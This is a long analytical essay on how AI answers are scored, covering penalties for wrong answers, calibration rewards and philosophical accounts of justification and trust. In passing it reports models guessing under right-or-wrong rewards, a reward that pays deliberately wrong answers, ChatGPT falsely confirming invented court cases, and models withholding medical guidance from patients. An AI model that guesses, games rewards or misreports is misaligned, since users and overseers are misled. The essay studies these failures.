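At the higher targets, the first system scores better if it leaves the 20 doubtful cases unanswered. Under right-or-wrong marking, leaving them unanswered would cut its score from 92 to 79.

A confidence target implies a judgment about how the harm of a wrong answer compares with the good of a right one. Suppose that, compared with no answer, a right answer does B good and a wrong one does C harm. If p is the probability that the answer is right, answering is worthwhile when pB > (1 − p)C, which means p > C/(B + C). A dermatologist who thinks a wrong diagnosis does nine times as much harm as a right one does good should want a target of 0.9.

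Kalai and colleagues agree that penalties would ideally reflect real harms, but they consider this impractical because the harms vary with the question, the application and the users. They would accept targets that are "somewhat arbitrary or even random" as long as the instructions state them. Stating the target is fairer, just as it is fairer to tell students about a penalty before an exam. It also allows one model to be the best at every target, because the model can become more cautious as the penalty rises. If the penalty is secret, a bold model will score best under some penalties and a cautious one under others.

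These are good reasons to state the target, but a stated target can still be the wrong one. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, used to deduct a quarter of a point for a wrong answer to a question with five options. That amounts to a target of 20%, at which blind guessing gains nothing on average. That target suits an exam, where a wrong answer hurts nobody, but a hospital would have no reason to use it.

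### A ranking that reverses at 4%

OpenAI illustrates the problem with the results of two now-outdated models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal model as one that gets as many questions right as possible while getting as few as possible wrong. Those aims conflict whenever a model is unsure. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%.

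On accuracy, o4-mini wins by two points. If each wrong answer costs λ points, the two models tie when

22 − 26λ = 24 − 75λ

so λ is 2/49, or about 0.04, which corresponds to a confidence target of 3.9%. (Because the published percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2% to 6%.) Above that, gpt-5-thinking-mini wins, and its lead grows quickly:

| Confidence target | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always "I don't know" |
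|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 13 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −56 | −201 | 0 |

The last column shows that the newer model's win is limited. Once the target passes 46%, a program that answered "I don't know" to everything would beat both models. This comparison is a little unfair to them, since they weren't told about any penalties when they answered. If the instructions had set a target of 75%, both might have abstained more often. The reversal at 4% is still a problem for anyone who ranks models by accuracy alone, because o4-mini comes first only if wrong answers do almost no harm.

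### Guessing by recent models

Models still differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer therefore subtracts as much as a right answer adds, which implies a confidence target of 50%. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, only four of 40 models at the launch in November 2025 scored above zero, the score of a program that never answers.

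The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

This rate is the share of questions a model guessed wrong, out of those it didn't answer correctly. In autumn 2026 it was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives much higher rates for OpenAI's models, at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Even these are lower than in the recent past. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, but has since removed some easy questions from the test.

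The rate doesn't measure how much a model knows. Artificial Analysis reported that MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%, in an earlier round, but that model is too small to be a useful source of knowledge. A model that knows 70% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest gets about 18 questions in 100 wrong, as does a model that knows 10% and guesses on 20% of the rest. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often but had the second-highest accuracy of all models.

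The definition of the hallucination rate also contains a norm. Artificial Analysis describes the rate as measuring how often a model answers incorrectly when it *should* have declined or admitted ignorance. But whether it should have declined depends on the information available to it beforehand. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly and estimates that chance accurately. With a confidence target of 50%, it ought to answer all of them. It will get about 60 right and 40 wrong, for a respectable net score of 20, but its hallucination rate will be 100%, the worst possible. The company's net score would therefore reward this model for answering, while its hallucination rate would reward it for declining.

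The choice also affects how real models rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had an accuracy of 68% and a net score of 46, so it must have got about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%. If its accuracy is a, then a − 0.11(1 − a) = 0.54, so it got about 59% of the questions right and less than 5% wrong. Claude ranks higher on accuracy but lower on net score, and the ranking reverses at a confidence target of roughly 35%. Someone who can easily check the answers might sensibly prefer Claude because it gives the right one more often, while someone who can't check might prefer Gemini because its full answers are right about 93% of the time, compared with 76% for Claude's.

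AA-Omniscience is one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis' overall index, in which Carbon ranked first when the company's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) appeared. So at least one prominent ranking now penalizes wrong answers, the kind of change Kalai and colleagues wanted.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence in training

Developers also have to choose a penalty for wrong answers, because they train language models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, the model learns to guess, as a test-taker should, because a wrong answer scores no worse than no answer. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a chart from OpenAI in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before this stage of training and matched it less closely afterwards.

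Damani, Puri and colleagues proposed a different reward in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). The model states a confidence q along with each answer, and the reward is

y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second part is the Brier score. Because that is a proper scoring rule, the model's expected reward is highest when q equals its real probability p of being right. The expected reward is then p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

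Not every proper scoring rule would work. If the developer subtracted log loss instead, a model whose best answer had a 50% chance of being right would have an expected reward of −0.19, even if it reported its confidence honestly. It could get zero by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. The wrong answer would earn a higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

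The version with the Brier score avoids this, but it still contains a norm. The Brier score weights all thresholds for acting equally, so this reward in effect prepares a model for every confidence target, with equal weight on each. A developer of medical software might care much more about targets above 90%, and would need a different reward.

Damani and colleagues found that their reward improved calibration without reducing accuracy. But when Wang and colleagues rewarded calibration, the model's confidence became no better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The Brier reward also never makes silence the better choice, because p² is never below zero. It trains a model to answer and state its confidence, and the user must decide whether that confidence is high enough.

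### Inductive risk

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that no amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, a sensible person would demand more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

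A hospital that declares a system good enough after it answers 92 of 100 questions correctly is accepting a hypothesis in this sense. The same result might be enough for a system that recommends moisturizers but far too little for one that rules out melanoma.

Heather Douglas argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) that such judgments are made long before anyone accepts a conclusion. Her main example is research on whether dioxins cause cancer. Different pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers and disagreed about how many showed tumours. There is no neutral way to handle the doubtful slides, because counting them as cancerous raises more false alarms and counting them as healthy misses more real tumours.

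People who mark AI answers have to decide how to treat doubtful cases. If a system names the right drug but gives only part of the dosing schedule, a marker could call the answer right, wrong or partial. AA-Omniscience puts partial answers in a separate category that neither raises nor lowers the net score. That is reasonable for a general test of knowledge, but a hospital might want to count an incomplete dosing schedule as an error.

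Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that values may help to settle how much evidence is enough but may not replace evidence, so scores that depend on values need not be just a matter of opinion. For example, a marker may treat incomplete doses as errors because patients could die from them, but she may not treat them as correct because her employer sells the system.

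### Publishing results at every target

Richard Jeffrey gave the best-known reply to Rudner in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). He thought scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and let other people decide what to do, since the same hypothesis may bear on many decisions with different stakes. An evaluator of AI could similarly publish how many answers a system gets right and wrong at every confidence target. Kalai and colleagues suggest comparing accuracy and error rates across targets to check for "behavioral calibration", where a model answers when its chance of being right is above the stated target and abstains otherwise. (Their printed definition reverses this.) A hospital could then look up the system's results at 90%, and someone writing a pub quiz could look at 20%.

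This reply shows that it is too strong to say every score contains a norm. The share of questions that o4-mini got right is a plain fact, and someone can report it without endorsing guessing. People apply a norm when they use that number to rank, train or buy models. Even then, the norm may be one that hardly anyone would dispute. To prefer gpt-5-thinking-mini to o4-mini, you only need to think that the harm of a wrong answer is more than about a twenty-fifth of the good of a right one. If one system scored higher than another at every target, nobody would have to decide how harmful errors are to choose between them.

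But Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon probably aren't like that, because the ranking of their published results reverses at a target of about 35%. A hospital can pick its own target and choose a model accordingly. But anyone who ranks one of them first on a leaderboard has to pick a target for everybody, and so does a developer deciding how cautious a chatbot should be by default. Many users also can't say what target they want. A patient reading at home may never have thought about how much worse a wrong diagnosis would be than none. Kalai and colleagues also note that some people disregard warnings of low confidence.

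A table of results by confidence target also treats all errors alike. Calling a melanoma harmless may lead to a patient's death, whereas calling a harmless mole a melanoma may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" is a "false trichotomy". An evaluator could publish separate results for each kind of error and let readers weigh them, but she would have to decide which kinds to distinguish. She would probably choose the ones whose harms differ most, which requires a value judgment.

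High accuracy targets also require large tests. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that a system is wrong less than 1% of the time when it chooses to answer. A system with an error rate of exactly 1% would still get through 299 answers without a mistake about 5% of the time. So she needs roughly 300 correct answers in a row to rule out a rate of 1% or more, and even then she accepts a 5% risk of being misled. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on what happens if she is wrong. Rudner argued that a scientist who merely reports a probability must still accept that it is the right probability, so the question of how much evidence is enough comes up again. Jeffrey's followers can say that she should publish the raw counts and let readers draw their own conclusions. That helps, but she still has to decide how many questions to ask, and a hospital with a 99% target may find that she asked only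 100, which is too few to show that the system meets it.

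## The case that an answer must be justified as well as correct

A hospital testing an AI system could ask enough questions, choose a sensible penalty for errors, and still learn only how often the system is right. Some philosophers and AI researchers think the hospital should also find out why the system is right. In their view, a correct answer may lack the grounds that would entitle anyone to believe it, yet it still gets full marks on a test that only counts correct answers.

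### Evidence and luck

Evidentialism is the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it fits the believer's evidence. Its best-known defenders are the philosophers Richard Feldman and Earl Conee. Suppose a dermatologist diagnoses rosacea on a hunch and has never noticed that her hunches are usually right. A reliabilist can say her belief is justified because it came from a reliable process, but an evidentialist will say it isn't, because she has no evidence for it. If she had kept a record of her hunches, the record would be evidence.

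Evidentialism is easier for users of AI to satisfy than it first appears. A dermatologist who knows that a system is right 92% of the time has good evidence for its answer. In *Machine Learning and Knowledge*, the philosopher Jonathan Vandenburgh accepts that users who believe an accurate model are following their evidence, if they have no other evidence against its answer. To find fault with the answer, a critic has to examine the system's grounds instead of the user's, and ask whether the answer depends on the patient's skin or on something else.

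Critics of evidentialism object that if all evidence consists of beliefs that need evidence of their own, the chain never ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* describes one solution, David Armstrong's proposal that some knowledge needs no supporting argument, only the right natural connection between the belief and the fact that makes it true.

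Some beliefs are justified and true, but their justification seems unconnected to what makes them true. Many philosophers defined knowledge as justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara had given a simpler one in about 770. A thirsty traveller sees what looks like water in a valley. It is a mirage, but there happens to be water in the same spot, hidden under a rock. His belief that there is water is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge, because what he saw had nothing to do with the water. Philosophers now call examples like this Gettier cases.

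AI models can do something similar. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models from 2025 questions about images but left out the images. The models often described the missing images in detail and answered accordingly. Across six widely used tests, they kept 70–80% of the accuracy they had with the images. The researchers then trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

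The 70–80% figure understates the images' importance because it includes answers that would be right by chance. On a test with four options, a model that scores 80% with images and guesses at random without them would keep 31% of its accuracy. A model that can answer without an image may also use the image when it has one. But the small model couldn't have used any images, so a high score on the test it took doesn't show that a system can read X-rays.

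### Answers that could easily have been wrong

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers trained models to detect the disease in chest X-rays, and many scored very well. DeGrave and colleagues showed in 2021 that some of this success came from an irrelevant cue. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from one collection and those of patients without it from another, and the collections differed in other ways, such as how much space there was above the patient's shoulders. A model could do well by telling the collections apart. When DeGrave and colleagues combined healthy lungs with backgrounds from COVID-19 patients' X-rays, the models performed worse.

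Vandenburgh argues that even if such a detector were reliable in practice, its users wouldn't *know* that a patient had Covid. He thinks knowledge requires safety, which means that the belief could not easily have been wrong. Philosophers define this using possible worlds, or ways things could have been. If d measures how different two worlds are, and ε is the largest difference that still counts as small, then a user who believes a system's output in world w has a safe belief if

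for every world w′ with d(w, w′) < ε in which the system gives the same output, that output is true in w′

Someone who reads 8:14 on a stopped clock at exactly 8:14 has a true belief, but it isn't safe, because a minute later the clock would have shown the same time and been wrong. Similarly, the Covid detector might have given the same diagnosis to a patient with healthy lungs who stood a little lower in the frame. Safety depends only on possible situations where the output stays the same, so a detector that misses half of all Covid cases can still give safe positive results.

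Vandenburgh shows that safety can differ from the familiar technical requirement that small changes to the input shouldn't change the output, because the size of a change in the input may not match the size of the change in the world. If a patient moves by a few centimetres, almost every pixel in the X-ray may change, although the world has hardly changed. If a hacker replaces a healthy patient's X-ray with an exact copy of a Covid patient's, the system gets an identical input in a very different world. An attacker can sometimes change a model's classification by altering a single pixel, but this makes its answers unsafe only where such an attack is reasonably likely. Similarly, people can mistake a painted mule for a zebra, but they still know a zebra when they see one at an ordinary zoo. To test for safety, an evaluator should therefore vary things that could easily have been different,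 such as the patient's position or the hospital.

The mix of patients also matters. Suppose a detector flags 90% of people with Covid, 90% of people with SARS and nobody else. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and one SARS patient, about 99% of its positive results will be right. In a hospital with 100 Covid patients and 50 SARS patients, only about 67% will be right. Vandenburgh suggests that a possibility counts as nearby when its probability is above some threshold. If so, even the correct diagnoses in the second hospital are unsafe, since any of those patients could easily have had SARS. Alvin Goldman's barn example has the same structure. A driver looks at a real barn, but the area is full of fake barn fronts that he couldn't tell from real barns, so he doesn't know that it is a barn.

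Whether an AI system gives its users knowledge depends largely on how much risk of error makes an answer unsafe. If a 1% chance is enough, hardly any system gives its users knowledge, and many doctors don't give it to their patients either. Vandenburgh thinks that people need knowledge before they stop inquiring and before they act. The claim about inquiry is plausible, but the claim about action is too strict for medicine, because a dermatologist who orders a biopsy for a 5% chance of melanoma is acting sensibly without knowing whether the patient has it.

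### The Justification Deficit

Developers usually train models to make accurate predictions, so a model can learn any feature that improves its predictions, even one that is irrelevant to the task. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, note that separate research communities study this problem under different names, including "shortcut learning" and "Clever Hans", after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language.

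*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) proves, in a simple setting, that training can lead a network to rely on an irrelevant feature. The correct label depends on whether two inputs match, so neither input helps alone. The irrelevant feature also tends to occur with the label in the training data. As SGD, the standard training method, adjusts the network in small steps to reduce its errors, this feature competes with the real signal and eventually suppresses it.

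*Beyond Accuracy*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes measuring a model's "Justification Deficit", the degree to which its confident predictions depend on causally irrelevant features. The paper tests this measure on two benchmarks with known causal structure, so the irrelevant features can be identified. High accuracy didn't guarantee a low deficit, and standard training routinely sacrificed justification for predictive performance. The paper presents the deficit as a diagnostic tool rather than a new training method, and as covering only one part of the gap between being right and being justified.

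A simple example shows how such a measure can disagree with accuracy. Suppose two models sort photos of gulls and warblers. One looks only at the background and says "gull" for water and "warbler" for land. The other looks only at the bird and is right 90% of the time. An evaluator could swap the background of each photo and record how much the model's confidence changes. The first model would switch from complete confidence in one bird to complete confidence in the other, the largest change possible, while the second wouldn't change at all. Their accuracy depends on how many birds in the test appear against an unusual background:

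| Birds against an unusual background | Accuracy of the background model | Accuracy of the bird model |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 50% | 50% | 90% |

On a test with few unusual photos, the model that never looks at the bird comes first.

Reliance on the background isn't always a mistake, though. Birdwatchers use habitat to identify birds, and an evidentialist would say that they are right to, because a bird over the sea really is more likely to be a gull. The first model's mistake is to ignore better evidence. A model can also depend on an irrelevant feature without any harm. Vandenburgh imagines one that has to work out whether x is 0 or 1, and is also given an irrelevant number y, which is 0 or 1 too. It calculates

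z = x + 0.3xy

and answers "1" if z is above 0.5. When x is 1, z is 1 or 1.3 depending on y, so an explanation of the model's answer might well mention y. But the model is always right. If its confidence rose with z, a measure of dependence on irrelevant features could penalize it anyway.

An earlier paper, *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning* (2019), proposed requiring a justification for each prediction. A classifier would check for support from similar training examples and output "I don't know" when it would otherwise have to extrapolate. This helps with unfamiliar inputs, but it probably wouldn't have caught the Covid shortcut, because the prediction for an X-ray with extra space above the shoulders could have been well supported by training images with the same feature.

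### Fluent answers without judgment

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) divide human judgment into seven stages and argue that language models differ fundamentally from people at each. People perceive the world, make sense of situations, draw on experience, have goals, reason about causes, monitor their own uncertainty and care about the result. A language model, they argue, only continues a text in a likely way. They call the result "Epistemia", a condition in which plausible language replaces weighing evidence, so that users feel they know something without having judged it. They think this condition persists even when a system's answers are accurate and calibrated.

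Some of their evidence comes from an experiment on three models that are now out of date. In *Decoding AI Judgment*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) showed the models the home pages of 2,302 news sites and asked whether each site was reliable. The models agreed with the rating company NewsGuard on 85–97% of the sites it considered unreliable. Asked for keywords to explain their ratings, they often gave "sensationalism" for unreliable sites and terms such as "neutral language" for reliable ones. But a site's tone is only a clue to its reliability. NewsGuard's staff also consider whether a site corrects its errors, among other things, which a home page may not show. GPT-4o mini called a third of the reliable sites unreliable, and all three models made this mistake more often with right-leaning sites. These mistakes would be expected if the models relied on surface clues, but the keywords are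 weak evidence that they did, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its rating.

*Reasoning or Rationalization?* (2026) tested the link between reasons and verdicts more directly. It used LLaDA, a language model that can fill in a text in any order, to check facts. When the researchers fixed a wrong verdict in advance and let the model write the justification, the justification supported the correct verdict in 44% of cases. When they supplied good justifications from the dataset, the model's verdicts were 97.1% accurate, so written reasons did affect its verdicts. But when the model worked on its own, it settled on a verdict within the first few steps and wrote most of the justification afterwards.

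Results like these suggest that language models respond to evidence at least sometimes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also overstate their case when they write that language models cannot monitor their uncertainty and must always produce an answer. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer more than half the questions on SimpleQA.

Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, accept the warning about fluent answers but think it rests on an unfair comparison, which credits humans with the support of their instruments, colleagues and institutions but considers the model in isolation. People, like models, are often overconfident and bad at reasoning about causes, and science works partly because other people check their claims. Astronomers can gain knowledge by using a telescope even though it doesn't perceive anything. In their view, whether an answer is justified depends on the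 whole practice of producing, checking and using it. That seems right about the telescope, but the practice still needs a way to check whether the instrument responds to what is in front of it.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves suggest testing whether a system expresses uncertainty or asks for missing information when it should, whether its conclusions change when the causes change, whether it still works when familiar correlations no longer hold, and whether it declines to answer when the evidence is too weak. These tests are sensible, but an evaluator would run each by giving the system new cases and marking its outputs. If a system passed them all and someone still said it lacked judgment, it would be hard to say what the hospital should do differently.

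### Verdicts about one person

Suppose a bus causes a crash, nobody sees whose bus it was, and the Blue Bus company runs 80% of the buses in the city. The company is 80% likely to be responsible, and civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely than not. Yet most people think it would be wrong to make the company pay on this evidence alone. Now suppose that half the city's buses are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the bus was blue. The probability is again 80%, but a court might well find against the company, a contrast philosophers call the proof paradox.

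Vandenburgh thinks some accurate AI systems offer only statistical evidence, like a bus company's market share. If 2% of patients have a disease, a system that never diagnoses it will be right 98% of the time without examining anybody. He thinks market share, unlike a witness, can't justify blaming Blue Bus for a crash because the judgment wouldn't be safe, meaning that another company's bus could easily have caused it. But a witness who is wrong a fifth of the time could easily have been wrong too. A better explanation may be that if the bus hadn't been blue, the witness would probably have said something different, whereas the company's market share would have been the same. It also matters who pays for the errors. If courts relied on market share, Blue Bus would pay for every crash after causing only about 80% of them, and its competitors would never pay, however badly they drove.

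The parallel with AI is strongest when someone uses a system's answer to blame or punish a person, as with the network said to recognize criminals by their faces. It is weaker in medicine, where doctors often prescribe the antibiotic that works for most patients before the laboratory has identified the infection, and few patients would feel wronged by this. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) makes a related distinction between justifying the use of a model for a whole population and giving one person the means to challenge a decision. Test results can establish that a model is reliable enough for the population, even if nobody understands how it works, but a person can't learn from them what was wrong with the decision about her.

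### Judging before the outcome is known

Another argument for looking at grounds is that justification is all people can assess when they have to decide. Suppose a guide has led groups across the same frozen lake every February for twenty years. The temperature has been well below freezing for weeks, and he has already crossed many times this winter. He says he knows that the ice is safe, and his group gets across. On the way back half an hour later, the ice breaks because of a hidden flaw that was there all along. Suppose a second guide had the same experience and made the same checks, but his ice was sound. Neither could have told which situation he was in. According to this argument, it makes no sense to say that only the second guide knew. We should judge both by the quality of their reasons, including whether they looked hard enough for defeaters (information that would undermine their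 belief) given how much was at stake. Whether they were right matters afterwards, when people learn which ways of checking ice work.

This argument is persuasive as advice to the dermatologist. She can't see whether the system's answer is true, so she can't follow the rule "rely on it only if it's true". But it conflicts with the safety condition, which also depends on facts that people can't see. The driver among the fake barns has no reason to suspect anything, and neither does the first guide. So people who agree that an answer must be justified still disagree about whether its user has to be able to tell that it is.

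Evaluators are also in a better position than the guide, because they can test the system on healthy lungs against a new background before any patient depends on it, much as someone could drill into the ice before the group sets out. The guide's record was weaker evidence than it looked, because people can often cross flawed ice without falling in.

### Whether reliability over more cases is enough

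*Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough* argues that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning implicitly. A deliberate reliabilist can reply that most of these examples show only that someone tested too few cases, since Goldman's definition of reliability already covers relevant situations that didn't arise. A stopped clock fails if anyone checks it at another time, and the Covid detector does worse on X-rays that separate the lungs from the background. The text-only model would presumably fail on questions that don't contain the same clues. The detector that confuses SARS with Covid is unreliable in the hospital with many SARS patients, and a test there would show it. The example of the model that calculates z also favors reliabilism, because it seems odd to object to the grounds of a system that can't go wrong.

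She can also accept the example of the guide on the ice. His way of judging ice had worked for years, so she can say he was justified but unlucky.

The bird classifier is a harder case for her. If gulls almost always appear over water, a model that identifies them by the background is very reliable in practice and fails only on photos that hardly anyone will take. She can add such photos to the test, but she needs a reason. If people might use the classifier at a zoo, where birds appear in unusual settings, her reason is still about reliability. But if she adds them because a classifier *ought* to rely on the bird, she has accepted that some grounds are better than others and has used that standard to choose her test photos.

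More cases don't help at all with the Blue Bus company, because the 80% is already correct and a thousand more crashes would only confirm it. A reliabilist can say that the court is justified in *believing* that the company was responsible but needs something more before making it pay. She then keeps her theory of justification but concedes that evaluating accuracy and calibration leaves out a standard that people need for some decisions.

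Reliable predictions also don't justify every conclusion people want to draw from them. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a model's reliability gives a scientist reason to believe its predictions, and an accurate account of which features it uses tells her how it works. But even together, these don't justify a claim about what causes the predicted outcome. If a model predicted melanoma from the colour of a mole, for example, a researcher couldn't conclude that the colour helped cause the cancer. *All you need is…. justification* argues that people who want to contest an algorithm's decision need to understand why the decision is correct more than they need to see the algorithm's inner workings. A reliable prediction may be enough for a patient deciding whether to have a mole removed, but a patient who wants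 to dispute the diagnosis needs to know what justifies it.

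## The case that trust depends on what the user can check

A patient who wants to dispute a diagnosis gets little use from the good evidence behind it if that evidence is in hospital test records she can't see. People who hold the fourth position therefore evaluate whether the person who has to decide what to do with a particular output can check it, for example by reading the study it cites.

### Humility, access and injustice

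In *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI*, Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) ask what a system must give its users for their reliance to be warranted, rather than prompted by fluent prose. They start from philosophical accounts of testimony in which a trustworthy source is competent and responsive to the people who depend on it. They derive from these accounts three conditions a system must meet besides accuracy.

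Epistemic humility requires a system to show the limits of its competence, tell users what to do about them, and keep doing so when users push back. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When one of them asked whether the decisions were real, ChatGPT said they were. Karnatak and colleagues count the first answer and the confirmation as separate failures, since a system could warn about its first answer but drop the warning when someone asks for confirmation. A test that grades only first answers would miss the second failure.

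Users have epistemic access only if they can, in practice, find out what supports a claim, see why the system chose those sources, and challenge the answer. Citations alone don't provide this. In a study of three legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues found hallucinations in 17% to 33% of responses, and some of these cited a real source that didn't support the claim. A lawyer can discover that a case was invented by searching for it, but if the case is real, she has to read it to discover that it doesn't say what the tool claims.

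To resist epistemic injustice, a system must not discount people's knowledge or needs because of who they are. Karnatak and colleagues illustrate this with IatroBench, a test of whether models cause harm by withholding medical help. The test ran 60 clinical scenarios ten times on each of six models. For 22 scenarios, it presented the same facts both as a patient's question and as a physician's. The five models in this comparison gave more complete guidance when the question seemed to come from a physician. In one example, a psychiatrist got detailed advice on safely reducing the dose of a drug, while a patient with the same problem got a generic referral. The scenarios described people who couldn't get ordinary care or had already tried it without success, yet a language model that marked the responses detected no harmful omission in 73% of those that a physician had rated as harmful.

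This shows unequal treatment more clearly than unwarranted reliance, since the psychiatrist may be fully entitled to rely on her answer even though a patient would have got less. Unequal treatment bears more directly on reliance in another of their cases, an audit of three models that match résumés to job descriptions. When researchers changed only the names, the models favoured names associated with white men over names associated with Black men in all 27 comparisons. A recruiter who relies on such a ranking has worse evidence about the candidates than she thinks.

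Karnatak and colleagues hold that doing well on one condition can't make up for failing another. Suppose an evaluator could score each condition from 0 to 1, and a hospital required at least 0.6 on each. A system that scores 0.9 for humility, 0.9 for access and 0.4 for resistance to injustice has a higher average than one that scores 0.7 on all three, but only the second system passes. Their claim is partly true by definition, because a threshold isn't a requirement if a system can miss it and still be good enough. The more substantive claim is that each condition has its own threshold. Karnatak and colleagues defend it by describing systems that meet two conditions but still have a distinct defect. For example, a system might admit its limits and respect its users but present its answers in a form they can't inspect. Someone could accept that this is a defect but deny that it always makes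 reliance unwarranted.

Nobody can yet produce such scores. Karnatak and colleagues say their framework is not a validated measuring instrument or a scoring rubric, and that deciding what counts as adequate humility or access will often take judgment and further research. A hospital could use the framework to decide what to look for, but not to rank two systems.

The demand for access also seems too strong for some cases. Doctors routinely act on blood tests without being able to inspect the laboratory's work. Karnatak and colleagues exclude outputs that serve only as low-stakes data points, but a blood test can decide whether someone has surgery. They might reply that a doctor can order a second test and that other people check the laboratory. If so, a user can sometimes be entitled to rely on an answer because someone else has done the checking.

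### Three other accounts of trustworthiness

Most users depend on other people's checks. A physician can't run thousands of security tests before reading a scan, as Ferrario (2024), in *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems*, points out, so she goes by clues such as certificates, explanations and other users' experience. He asks when such clues justify her level of confidence, or credence, that a system is trustworthy. Suppose a company installs many copies of an alarm for sepsis, and a year later each copy has a 90% chance of still meeting the standard its designers set. A nurse's credence c is exactly right if it equals that chance, r. Her way of assessing the system is reliable if it tends to give a high proportion of credences for which

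|c − r| ≤ ε

where ε is the error that the evaluator is willing to tolerate. Her credence is justified if and only if a reliable way of assessing the system produced it. Suppose ε is 0.05 and two nurses are both 88% confident. If the first got her figure from a certification scheme that usually comes close, she is justified. If the second got hers from an attractive interface, she isn't, although her figure is just as accurate.

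This too is reliabilism, applied to the user. Durán and Formanek asked whether a computer process reliably gives true results, while Ferrario asks whether a person's way of judging the system reliably gives her the right amount of confidence. A user can therefore be unjustified in her confidence in an excellent system, or justified in her low opinion of a bad one. One weakness is that a nurse who assumes 90% everywhere would always be within the margin, even if she could never tell a working alarm from a failing one. If the chance instead reflected each copy's history, such as its recent malfunctions, her habit would often mislead her. But nobody can observe that chance directly, and Ferrario says its main use is theoretical.

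Ferrario lets the designers set the standard, which is a problem if they set a bad one. Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, imagine a cancer-detecting system whose design leaves it unable to recognise the simplest tumours. It works as its designers intended, but it is less trustworthy than a system that finds those tumours. They conclude that an AI system's obligations come from its function, which depends partly on its designers' intentions and partly on what systems of its kind have done to stay in use. The function of hearts is to pump blood because pumping blood helped our ancestors survive. Similarly, cancer-detecting systems stay in use partly because they find tumours, so one that can't find simple tumours is malfunctioning, whatever its designers wanted. A system is trustworthy if it is strongly enough disposed to meet its obligations, and the context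 determines how strong is enough.

On this account, users need to be able to check a system's reasons only if its function requires it. Simion and Kelp think that a credit-scoring system owes people an explanation because they need to know how to improve their scores. They argue that a diagnostic system may owe patients much less, because a layperson would understand little of a complicated diagnosis even with a full explanation. That underestimates what patients can use. A patient may not follow how a network weighs the pixels in a photo of her skin, but she can understand that nobody tested it on skin like hers, and she might then ask for a second opinion. A history of success can also create the wrong obligations. If people keep using a chatbot because it agrees with them, flattery might count as part of its function.

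*Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, a framework that Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google published in March 2026, covers systems that pursue their own questions with little human input, for example by running experiments or reporting news. Under the framework, such a system needs competence, falsifiability and epistemically virtuous behavior. Competence includes telling established facts from speculation and updating related beliefs when something changes. A system that learns there is a new pope, for example, should reconsider what it says about the Catholic Church's views. A falsifiable system can lay out its evidence and tools and state what would show its conclusion to be wrong. Virtuous behavior includes telling the truth, admitting ignorance and revising mistaken beliefs. Marchal and colleagues judge it by what the system does, regardless of its inner states.

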